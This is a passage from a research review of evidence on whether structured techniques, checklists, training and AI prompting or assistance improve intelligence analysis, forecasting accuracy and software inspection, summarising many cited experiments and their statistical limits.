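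*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) tested this with professional analysts. Groups using a crowdsourcing platform wrote better-reasoned reports than the analysts did with their organisations' normal methods and tools. The effect was very large, with a Cohen's d of 1.37 (the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores). If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen report from the platform would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 83% of the time.

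However, the study changed the group work, the software and the technique at once. Isolating the technique's effect would require comparing groups that used the same software with and without Contending Analyses.

Another SWARM experiment, reported in *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), suggests that team size may matter a great deal. Teams of 5 to 21 people had 48 hours to solve a set of reasoning problems and explain their answers. Online raters then saw two teams' explanations side by side and chose the better justified one. They preferred a 21-person team's explanation to a 5-person team's 82% of the time, an effect size of 1.29. Six experts, all with postgraduate training in reasoning and experience teaching logic, preferred the larger team's explanation 85% of the time.

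So adding people can improve rated reasoning about as much as the whole SWARM package did. The tasks were different, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable. But if the analysts' ordinary reports had fewer contributors than the platform reports, that difference alone could explain much of the platform's advantage.

### Does better-rated reasoning mean a more accurate answer?

Both experiments graded reasoning, so their results may be circular if the platforms prompted people to do what the graders rewarded.

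SWARM has a built-in form on which users rate drafts before choosing one. In several of its research exercises, the Melbourne team scored finished reports on a scale from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. The two overlap considerably:

| SWARM's form for drafts | Closest standard on the ODNI scale |
|---|---|
| Logic | Clear and logical argumentation |
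| Alternatives | Analysis of alternatives |
| Evidence | Description of sources, data and methods |
| Correctness | Accurate judgments |
| Completeness, clarity, format | No direct counterpart |

The ODNI scale also covers matters that SWARM's form doesn't, such as expressing uncertainty and separating information from assumptions. But if the graders in the 2020 study used this scale or a similar one, teams had received many of the grading criteria in advance through SWARM.

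The last match in the table is weaker than it looks. Reports earn 0 to 3 points on eight of the nine standards, but accuracy gets no score. Van Gelder notes in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019) that adding up the points therefore leaves out the standard at "the very heart of good intelligence". Van Gelder, who led the SWARM project, also describes raters who felt that the scale encouraged box-ticking. For example, a tired rater could check that a report separates facts from assumptions somewhere without working out what its assumptions are.

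*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a 2018 study by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, found that scores on the scale broadly matched those given by SWARM team members who judged the same reports in a different way. This gives some support to the scale as a measure of reasoning, but because both groups were grading reasoning, it doesn't show whether higher-scoring reports reached more accurate conclusions.

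Better-rated reasoning tends to support more accurate answers, but the two are only loosely linked, and the link varies a lot between problems. The problems in the team-size experiment had known answers, so the researchers could compare ratings with accuracy. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account. The 218 online raters preferred the explanation that supported the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time, and the experts did so 74.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

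One problem concerned a person without a flying licence who belonged to one of two groups of 100 people. In group A, 20% had a licence, and in group B, 60% did. Since 80 people in A and 40 in B had no licence, the chance that the person belonged to A was 80 out of 120, or 67%. Only 7% of answers were correct. Online raters preferred the explanation for the more accurate answer 55% of the time and experts 45%, both close to chance. On another problem, identifying the source of a text, only 17% of answers were correct, yet online raters preferred the explanation for the more accurate answer 77% of the time.

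The difference may be due to how easy the answer is to check. Once somebody has found the source of a text, anyone can look at it. The researchers similarly note that one link to a street view is enough to convince a whole team where in São Paulo a photograph was taken. Answers to intelligence questions can seldom be checked so easily. Most of the test problems also contained all the information needed to solve them. Good reasoning is therefore likely to be less closely related to correct answers on real questions than these figures suggest.

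The same experiment could have tested structure directly. Half of the 18 teams followed a simplified Delphi procedure, in which members worked alone for the first 24 hours and then shared their answers to reach a consensus. The other half could work together as they wished from the start. The researchers preregistered a hypothesis about which procedure would be more accurate, but both papers pool the two sets of teams and don't report the comparison.

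### Laying out an argument in boxes

In other loose methods, analysts lay out the parts of an argument but get no rules for weighing it. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme has six parts. For example, the claim might be that Harry is a British citizen. The grounds are that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant, which connects the grounds to the claim, is that people born there are generally British. The backing for the warrant is the law on nationality. The rebuttal lists exceptions, such as Harry having become an American, and the qualifier is "presumably".

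*An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of Toulmin's scheme by MITRE, a US research organisation, on 22 of its staff, many of whom had experience as analysts. Twelve read an article arguing that better health care can be cheaper, and the other ten read a prediction that the Saudi monarchy would fall within ten years. The researchers had left serious holes in both arguments. Participants rated the argument's soundness on a five-point scale, took a short tutorial, spent about 44 minutes sorting the argument into Toulmin's categories, and rated it again. If the scheme helped them see the holes, their second rating should have been lower.

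After people applied Toulmin's scheme, ratings of the health article fell by 0.6 points, but ratings of the Saudi article rose by a statistically insignificant 0.2. The researchers had written the Saudi article to fit Toulmin's categories, so the scheme may be more useful for disorganised arguments. But the evidence for any benefit is weak. The result for the health article passed the usual significance threshold only because the researchers used a one-sided test. There was also no control group, so thinking about the article for another 44 minutes might have had the same effect. And since neither article was sound, the experiment can't show whether people became more discerning or just more critical of everything.

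A second part of the experiment strengthens this last worry. Each participant received a diagram that someone else had made of the article they hadn't read, rated the argument from the diagram alone, and then read the article. Ratings of the health argument were 1.2 points lower from the diagram than after reading. People who found a diagram hard to follow tended to mark the argument down more (a correlation of −.68). Cheikes and colleagues conclude that the diagrams had probably confused people instead of revealing weaknesses. Something similar could have lowered the ratings in the first part, where people who found the boxes harder to fill in also changed their ratings more.

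Diagrams of the same Saudi article also varied, from 1 to 22 grounds and from 98 to 1,205 words. Nine of the ten participants filled in at least one rebuttal, although the article contained none. Noticing a missing rebuttal is useful, but a colleague who sees only the diagram can't tell whether the rebuttal came from the article or the person who drew it.

This variation undermines one of the main claims for such tools. *Structured Argumentation for Analysis*, which describes a tool from the research institute SRI, says that recording analysts' thinking as structured arguments makes the results easier to understand and compare. SRI's method reminds analysts of all the indicators to consider, which might produce more uniform diagrams than MITRE's blank boxes did. MITRE's researchers thought that more training and more prescriptive templates might work better, although they expected analysts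 to dislike them. They found only one earlier experiment on teaching Toulmin's scheme, a 1992 study of school students' writing, and it showed no advantage over a control group. Much of the research on argument maps, a broader family of such diagrams, also concerns teaching. It tests whether drawing maps makes students better critical thinkers, not whether a map improves a particular judgment.

### The wider dispute

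*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a RAND pilot review, is the best-known study of these techniques in actual use. The reviewers read 63 reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. The 18 reports that showed signs of a structured technique covered a broader range of outcomes than the others, in which analysts mostly assumed that current trends would continue. Those 18 were also somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments and somewhat more logically argued.

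The main finding is nearly true by definition, because the most common technique in the sample was writing alternative scenarios, and a report built around several scenarios will discuss several outcomes. The agencies also hadn't assigned techniques at random, so analysts may have used them on topics that already called for alternatives. The reviewers didn't examine accuracy. They called for larger reviews and experiments with groups of analysts, but the intelligence community didn't fund a continuation.

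Artner and colleagues also list earlier studies, with mixed results. Of two experiments with military analysts published in 2000, one found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy, and the other found little effect. In two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of scenarios reply that their purpose is to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to predict one. The reviewers compare this kind of analysis to football scouting, which helps a coach prepare for an opponent without predicting who will win. But a policymaker who must choose which future to prepare for first still needs to know how likely each one is, and Tetlock's results suggest that scenarios can distort those estimates.

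A 2023 review of research on three popular techniques found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's preferred view, but none for ACH. Even the two supported techniques depend on how people use them. Five people brainstorming together usually come up with fewer different ideas than five people working alone who then pool their lists. That suggests collecting ideas separately before any discussion, much as the Delphi teams in the SWARM experiment did, although more ideas don't guarantee a better final judgment.

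The evidence on devil's advocacy is less consistent than the 2023 review's conclusion might suggest. Artner and colleagues cite research in which devil's advocacy did not always lead people to re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in their original view. After hearing a colleague play the critic, a group may feel it has dealt with the objections. Genuine disagreement, which rival reports can bring out, may be harder to dismiss.

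Many practitioners say the techniques can help produce insight and make reasoning visible to readers, benefits that these experiments barely test, but they doubt that a technique can replace expertise. A National Intelligence University publication (2024) reports a similar view of the official standards for analysis, which champions and many critics credit with raising "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". This seems plausible. Van Gelder argues that experts can often go straight to the weak point of a report, while novices need explicit rules, so one set of instructions will give novices too little help and experts too much. If that is right, flexible methods should help experienced analysts most and ordered ones should help beginners. TRACE's advantage among people who weren't analysts doesn't fit this prediction neatly, but no experiment here compared the two kinds of method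 at different levels of experience.

RAND returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, in which Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose adding forecasting methods to existing techniques such as scenario planning and red-team analysis. Analysts would ask more precise questions and attach probabilities to their answers. The paper doesn't test this combination. Precise questions with stated probabilities would also let an agency find out later which analysts and techniques had been accurate.

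### Software that comments on analysts' drafts

IARPA's next programme, REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), announced in January 2023, puts the structure in feedback on the draft rather than in the analyst's method. It funds software that reads a draft report, suggests further evidence, including contrary evidence, and points out strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning. IARPA's *REASON* page compares the software to an automated grammar checker. Analysts can write as they normally do and decide how to respond to each comment, which avoids the complaint that structured techniques take too much time.

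IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) illustrates the need for the software with the case of "Curveball", an informant who supplied almost all the US intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities and had made it up. But contrary evidence already existed in that case. People discounted or ignored it, and nobody told policymakers about the signs of fabrication. Software that finds contrary evidence will therefore help only if analysts take that evidence seriously.

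IARPA planned nearly four years of development, with a separate team to test whether the software helps analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports. Its programme page gives no results. The value of future results will depend on what the testers count as better. According to HSToday, the programme defines reasoning as strong when it logically substantiates a report's judgments. If the software and the graders share that definition, this grading may be circular too. A more informative test would give analysts questions with known answers and check whether those who received the comments answered more questions correctly.

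## Which kinds of structure improve forecasts?

Forecasting is a good way to test structure because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The experiments on looser analytic methods mostly graded people's reasoning, and the main experiment on ACH used one invented problem. In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to many real events, and a Brier score measures their accuracy.

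### An hour of training

Between 2011 and 2015, five university teams competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) reports training experiments that one team, the Good Judgment Project, ran with its volunteers. Each year, the volunteers chose which to forecast of 100 to 150 questions that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or none. The training was designed to take no more than an hour, and the tournament that followed lasted about nine months.

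In the first year, there were two kinds of training, each with an acronym to help people remember it:

- Scenario training (QUEST) told people to question their views, use plausible best and worst cases, explore their assumptions, consider several of them, and take heed of biases.
- Probability training (CHAMP) covered comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases.

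The researchers merged the two in the second year. From the third year, they taught a longer list called CHAMPS KNOW. Its first half added advice on finding information, updating forecasts, reviewing past mistakes and choosing questions. The second half, which was about politics, told forecasters to know the power players, the norms of institutions, other perspectives and wildcards.

| Year | Training | Brier score, trained | Brier score, untrained | Improvement |
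|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability (CHAMP) | 0.38 (119 people) | 0.42 (152 people) | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario (QUEST) | 0.38 (113) | 0.42 (same 152) | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 0.34 (205) | 0.39 (194) | 12% |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 0.32 (97) | 0.34 (116) | 6% |
| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW, revised | 0.35 (102) | 0.38 (131) | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year. (The paper's text accidentally swaps the two groups in year 4, which would make training look harmful. The figures above follow its table of results.)

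These scores use the original version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question, it is twice the version given earlier, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The improvement in the first year is about what a person would gain by putting 56% instead of 54% on the outcome that happened. That gain is small but worthwhile, since the training took less than an hour and trained forecasters didn't spend significantly more time on their forecasts afterwards.

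Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that training improved both calibration and resolution in the first two years of the tournament. Forecasts are well calibrated when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and they have good resolution when they distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

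The size of the effect is uncertain. The control group had no training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lessons' content from the effect of having any lesson at all. The analysis also includes only people who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year, and by the second year most of them were returning volunteers. If training affected who stayed, the groups were no longer strictly random. Among newcomers, who give a cleaner comparison, training improved scores by 10%, 3% and 7% in years 2, 3 and 4. None of these results was significant by itself, but the groups were fairly small and all three results favored training.

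Part of the benefit of training probably came from more frequent updating. In year 1, trained people made 1.58 forecasts per question and untrained people made 1.35. In year 3, the figures were 4.27 and 1.90. The tournament scored forecasts every day a question was open, so people who revised their forecasts when news arrived had an advantage. Chang and colleagues estimate that more frequent forecasting explained some of the effect of training in years 1 and 3, but found no clear sign of this in the other two years. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), an article on forecasting that shares its title with Heuer's book, also lists frequent updating among the key predictors of accuracy. An evaluator who judges an output only once wouldn't get this part of the benefit.

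### Scenario training did as well as probability training

In the first year, scenario training improved accuracy as much as probability training did. This is surprising given the results for ACH, because the researchers designed scenario training to resemble the training that intelligence agencies already gave their analysts, with its emphasis on assumptions, possible futures and causes. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that numerical methods help and qualitative ones don't. The result also seems to conflict with Tetlock's earlier experiments, in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate.

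One possible explanation is that QUEST was less qualitative than its name suggests. It taught people that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, and it had them turn their best and worst cases into a sensible 95% confidence interval. Analysts in the ACH experiment gave probabilities that didn't add up to 1, and correcting this statistically removed about a third of their error. QUEST also had no scoring rule like ACH's, so forecasters could use its reminders and still reach a forecast however they thought best.

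Another explanation is that the two modules overlapped. Both warned about common biases, and either may have made people think a little harder before choosing a number. The combined training in year 2 did hardly better (12%) than each module had done alone, as one would expect if they had much the same effect. But the questions differed from year to year, and the comparison between the modules comes from only one year.

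### Comparison classes

A comparison class is a set of similar past cases. The base rate in those cases gives the forecaster a starting point to adjust. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. At the time, eight of the world's 194 countries, or about 4%, had nuclear weapons or probably did. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to about 13%, and looking only at the Middle East raises it to about 17%. Iraq could still have had such weapons, since it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, but with base rates this low, a judgment of "highly probable" required strong additional evidence. A weakness of the method is that the starting point depends heavily on which cases count as similar.

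In year 4, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes for the CHAMPS KNOW principles they had used. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the forecasts. They scored each forecast relative to others on the same question, with lower scores being better:

| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
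| Selecting the right questions | 330 | 0.26 |
| Knowing the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunting for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| No box ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters (no boxes shown) | 6,622 | 0.49 |

Forecasts explained using comparison classes were the most accurate. The probability principles, taken together, were also associated with better scores, but the political principles were not.

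Using comparison classes may not have caused the higher accuracy. Forecasters chose their own labels and may have ticked a box without doing what it described. Better forecasters may also have preferred comparison classes. Scoring each forecast against others on the same question adjusts for difficulty, but forecasters can only use a comparison class where similar past cases exist, so the advantage may not extend to other questions. Such labels can mislead. Forecasts labelled as post-mortems scored poorly, probably because people usually conduct a post-mortem after a forecast has already gone wrong.

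Reported use of comparison classes can't explain most of the benefit of training either, because they appear in fewer than one in ten of the trained forecasters' explanations. The remaining explanations would still average about 0.43, compared with 0.49 for untrained forecasters.

### Reasoning templates for AI forecasters

Chang and colleagues suggest testing each principle separately. That would take several large tournaments with people, but researchers can test a language model by changing one sentence of the prompt and asking the same questions again. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, testing 37 additions to a plain request for a probability. They used four models and 100 questions that were settled after the models' training data ended.

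| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Ask how often the event would happen in 100 similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical base rate | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Imagine that the event has happened, then that it hasn't, and explain what led to each (premortem) | −0.008 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| State a prior and update it (Bayesian reasoning) | +0.030 |
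| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

The models' average scores were about 0.21 (on the usual 0-to-1 scale), so the gains were small. In the main analysis, the only reliable effects were the two harmful ones at the bottom of the table. A simpler analysis found that three prompts helped, including the two about base rates and similar cases. It probably overstates how certain the gains are, because it treated every forecast as independent even though the same questions and models appeared repeatedly. Neither the pros-and-cons prompt nor the premortem reliably helped, although both resemble "consider the opposite", a standard technique in which people look for reasons their first answer might be wrong.

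The Bayesian prompt made forecasts less accurate, even though Bayesian reasoning is the correct way to combine a base rate with new evidence. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of the calculation without doing it. The forecasts fit this explanation fairly well. With the Bayesian prompt, they were on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 points for the plain request. More extreme forecasts are better only if the forecaster knows more, and the prompt supplied no new information. But extremeness can't fully explain the lost accuracy, because asking a model to reason step by step also led to more extreme forecasts, about 17 points from 50%, without making them less accurate.

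In a second study, the researchers combined the more promising prompts, borrowed others from earlier research, and added two models trained to reason at length before answering. None of the prompts reliably improved forecasts. One made them worse by 0.023, even though experienced human forecasters had written it. Its instructions were to state the odds, think of two or three related events, give new odds assuming that each had happened, and then settle on a final figure.

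Training a model on outcomes may be a better way to teach it these habits. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to forecast disruptions and scored on what happened. The share of its answers that anchored on a base rate rose from 9% before training to 50% afterwards, although nobody had prompted it to use one. This suggests that base rates improve forecasts enough for a model to learn to use them when it is trained for accuracy. However, an automated evaluator counted these habits, and the model may have become more accurate for other reasons.

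### Breaking a question into parts

People are often advised to split a hard question into easier ones, but the probabilities they give to the parts tend to add up to too much, as they did in the ACH and fault-tree experiments. Subquestions that only inform the main forecast avoid this problem because nobody has to add up their probabilities.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether subquestions improve forecasts, using 500 questions about events in late 2025. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each main question, and a model researched and forecast them. Another model then used all this material to forecast the main question. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.132, compared with 0.141 when it had only the research on the main question. The version with subquestions scored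 better in 94.4% of random resamplings of the data, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

The whole improvement in the version with subquestions came from calibration, where the error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't (0.083 instead of 0.091, where higher is better). This suggests that the gain came from splitting the question and not from extra information, which should have improved that separation. The version with subquestions did have more research to draw on, and the agents did this research two days later. Both results are uncertain with 500 questions. On the full set of questions, all the models gave "yes" too high a probability on average (between 37% and 42%, when only 29% of the events happened), so a simple statistical correction might achieve much of what the subquestions did.

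### A base rate plus separate adjustments

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, tested a much stricter procedure called AuditForecast, which resembles the Bayesian template that failed in the 2025 study. An AI agent first looks for a statistical model that suits the question, such as a model of how much a share price usually moves in a week. It finds the data that the model needs and uses computer code to calculate a base probability. Next, it looks for relevant factors that the model leaves out and gives each one a multiplier. Multipliers above 1 make the event more likely and those below 1 make it less likely. A fixed formula then combines them:

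final odds = base odds × multiplier₁ × multiplier₂ × … × multiplierₙ

The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For example, a base probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If two factors have multipliers of 2 and 1.5, the final odds are 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. This is correct only if the factors are separate pieces of evidence. If both are reports of the same announcement, counting it once gives odds of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or 33%. The procedure therefore includes checks that the factors don't overlap and that the base probability doesn't already reflect them.

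AuditForecast had a lower (better) Brier score than ordinary agents that searched the web, discussed the evidence in prose and then chose a number. The gap ranged from 1% to 28% across nine comparisons, which covered three models and three sources of questions, with up to 831 questions per model. With the strongest model on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events, the score fell from 0.103 to 0.087. The market's own prices scored 0.106. Structure can't do much when there is little useful information to organise. On sports questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, every method using the strongest model scored about 0.25, which is no better than always saying 50%.

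This procedure probably worked where the Bayesian prompt had failed because the models were newer and because it gave them real data and left the arithmetic to a computer. The Bayesian prompt only told a model to reason in a Bayesian style, in a single response. It probably also helped that many of the questions were about share and cryptocurrency prices, for which good statistical models exist. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the adjustments improved this only to 0.094.

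A smaller test on 37 events compared versions of the procedure:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 0.076 |
| Base probability with no adjustments | 0.080 |
| Adjustments added to the probability instead of multiplying the odds | 0.081 |
| Agent weighs the factors in prose and chooses a number | 0.082 |
| No check against counting what the base probability covers | 0.082 |
| No check for overlapping factors | 0.082 |

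If these differences are real, adjusting a base rate carelessly was slightly worse than leaving it alone. But 37 events are far too few to be confident about gaps this small, and the researchers report no significance tests for them. The evidence from the main comparison that the whole procedure helps is much stronger than the evidence here about which parts matter.

Cao and colleagues also made some use of the record that AuditForecast leaves, by having an AI grader review its forecasts about share prices after the outcomes were known. The grader judged that 73% of the adjustments had gone in the right direction and that 66% were about the right size. When the size was wrong, the agent had usually overstated the factor. It had also missed about a quarter of the important factors that it could have found at the time. Gustafson hoped structured records would make this kind of feedback possible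 for human analysts. Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested whether giving the agent such feedback improves its later forecasts.

### Groups that compare forecasts

Other methods structure how a group works. In the Delphi method, experts answer alone, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise, often over several rounds. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds an open discussion. Each expert makes a private estimate, the group discusses the differences, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average the second estimates. In both methods, people commit to an answer before they hear from others, which keeps one confident person from setting everyone's starting point.

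Research on human groups is fairly encouraging. Mellers and colleagues found that working in teams improved both calibration and resolution in the Good Judgment Project. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) cites several studies in which structured discussion improved experts' forecasts. In two of them, it improved calibration even though the experts all had the same background material. But averaging people's first answers already removes a lot of error, so a discussion protocol is only worth the time if the average of the answers people give afterward is more accurate than the average of their first answers.

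Schneider and Schramm had three AI models forecast 202 questions from a forecasting tournament. Each model made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and revised its own. The researchers compared the group's median forecast before and after revision using log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

| Group | Log loss before | Log loss after | p |
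|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | .017 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | .18 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | .14 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | .72 |

Discussion improved the forecasts of groups of different models by about 4% but did not improve those of groups made up of copies of the same model. A plausible reason is that copies are likely to make the same mistakes, so they can't correct each other. The evidence is weak, because the researchers ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and with the usual correction the one significant result would just miss the threshold. Giving the models different information to share did not help more, but the extra information hadn't made their individual forecasts more accurate,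 so they had little useful knowledge to pool.

### AI assistants for human forecasters

An AI assistant could also lead a person through a structured method. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people predicted six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would cross the Mediterranean in December 2023. One group used an assistant instructed to start from similar past cases, break problems into parts, weigh the evidence on both sides and give a range. A second group used the same model instructed to neglect base rates and be overconfident. A control group used an older, weaker model that didn't make forecasts.

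Both groups with the stronger model made smaller errors than the control group, by 24% with the good instructions and 28% with the bad ones. The difference between the two was not significant, so the experiment does not clearly show that the structured advice helped. The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* also notes that the experiment does not isolate the mechanism. Getting a number from a capable model may have been enough to reduce errors.

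One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected this result. Many people seem to have confused computing power with the price of Bitcoin. People with the badly instructed assistant tended to predict much larger numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the well-instructed assistant reduced error by 41% and the badly instructed one by 29%, a significant difference. The researchers decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so this difference is still a hypothesis to test in another experiment.

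An assistant may improve individual forecasts and still make the group's forecast worse, though the same reservation applies to this result. Without the Bitcoin question, individuals with the badly instructed assistant still did better than the control group, but the error of their median forecast was 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for people with the well-instructed assistant. The badly instructed assistant had probably pushed many people in the same direction, as the checklist did in the earlier worked example, and shared errors don't cancel out when forecasts are combined.

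The 2024 experiment had no unaided group. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot that had one. In the pilot, 77 people forecast real events on Polymarket, some with an AI model and some without. Ming later sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
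| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Overall, the people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than those without it and much worse than the AI alone. Those who formed their own view before consulting the AI were less accurate than someone who always says 50%, although this approach sounds like a sensible safeguard against over-reliance. According to Ming, they used the AI to reinforce their own reasoning instead of challenging it.

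These differences don't show that one method is better than another, because people chose their own. The nine who reasoned back and forth also scored much higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking, so they might have done well with any method. The other small group also had only nine people, and its average is very uncertain (95% interval 0.206 to 0.427).

Ming also gave a separate group of 30 people a "Socratic" assistant that withheld answers and asked questions to prompt their reasoning. Slightly more of them reasoned back and forth with it (30%, compared with 21% in the main group), but those who would otherwise have copied its answers scored 0.149, no better than people without AI. Users disliked it, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10. Ming built it on the weakest type of model in the study, so a stronger one might ask more useful questions. But when an AI forecasts better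 than the person using it, withholding its forecast deprives them of the most useful help it can give.

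## Do checklists and rating forms make human evaluators more accurate?

An experimenter can test people who evaluate finished work straight away by giving them a document with known faults, whereas forecasters have to wait for events to show whether they were right. Software engineers have run such tests since the 1990s to find out whether checklists, a standard tool in software inspection, help reviewers catch more faults.

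### Inspecting software

In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 computer science graduate students look for faults in two software specifications, documents that state what a program must do. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. The specification for a steam generator's water-level monitor had 42 known faults, and the one for a car's cruise control had 26. The researchers found these faults by studying the documents rather than planting them, so they may have missed others.

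People worked in teams of three. Each member read the specification alone for up to two hours, and the team then met to combine its findings. Everyone received a list of eight broad types of fault, such as missing functions and ambiguous information. What else they received depended on the method:

- Unguided readers got nothing more.
- Checklist readers all got the same list of detailed questions, which the researchers had drawn from several industrial checklists.
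- Scenario readers each got a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

| Share of known faults that teams found | Unguided | Checklist | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
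| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The checklist didn't help either group, and the professionals did significantly worse with it than without it. That last result is tentative because each figure for the professionals is the average of only two teams. The professionals also found fewer faults than the students overall, possibly because the specifications were mostly in a formal notation and the students were taking a course in formal methods.

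The scenarios worked much better, but they changed two things at once. They gave people procedures for finding faults, and they gave each team member a different job. Three people with the same checklist may spend much of their time finding the same faults, so the division of labour might explain the gain even if the procedures were no better than a checklist.

In the student experiment, Porter and colleagues found that scenario readers were better at finding the faults assigned to them and no worse at finding the rest, even though the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did.

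The scenarios' advantage may not be reliable. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original researchers' materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped. They also found no significant difference between checklist and unguided reading, so the finding that checklists don't help is more consistent than the finding that scenarios do.

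*Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (Hatton, 2008), a larger study of code, also found no evidence that checklists significantly improved inspections. It analysed 308 inspections by industrial engineers. Adding a second inspector did help. Individuals found 53% of the faults on average and teams of two found 76%, close to the 78% (1 − 0.47²) expected if two people each have an independent 53% chance of finding a fault.

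Meetings may not be the best way to combine what two readers find. In Porter and Votta's experiment with professionals, teams found 5.0% of all the faults for the first time in their meetings, but failed to record another 6.7% that a member had already found alone. The student teams also lost more faults than they gained in meetings. Merging everyone's lists would have avoided these losses, though someone would still have had to remove the false alarms.

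These experiments mostly compared how many real faults people found, so there is much less evidence about false alarms. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates who used a checklist found more faults than unguided readers and raised half as many false alarms. It also cites another student experiment that found no significant difference in efficiency between the two methods.

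### Telling reviewers what to look for

Braz and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which suggests that a single instruction can help more than a checklist. They asked 150 developers to review a code change with two planted security faults. The code exposed sensitive user data in an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. The first received no special instructions, and the second was told to look for security faults. The other two received that same instruction plus either a general security checklist or a seven-item version tailored to this code.

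| Group | People | Found the exposed data | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Told to look for security faults | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same, plus general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same, plus tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper's table misprints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of the 41 people found the fault.)

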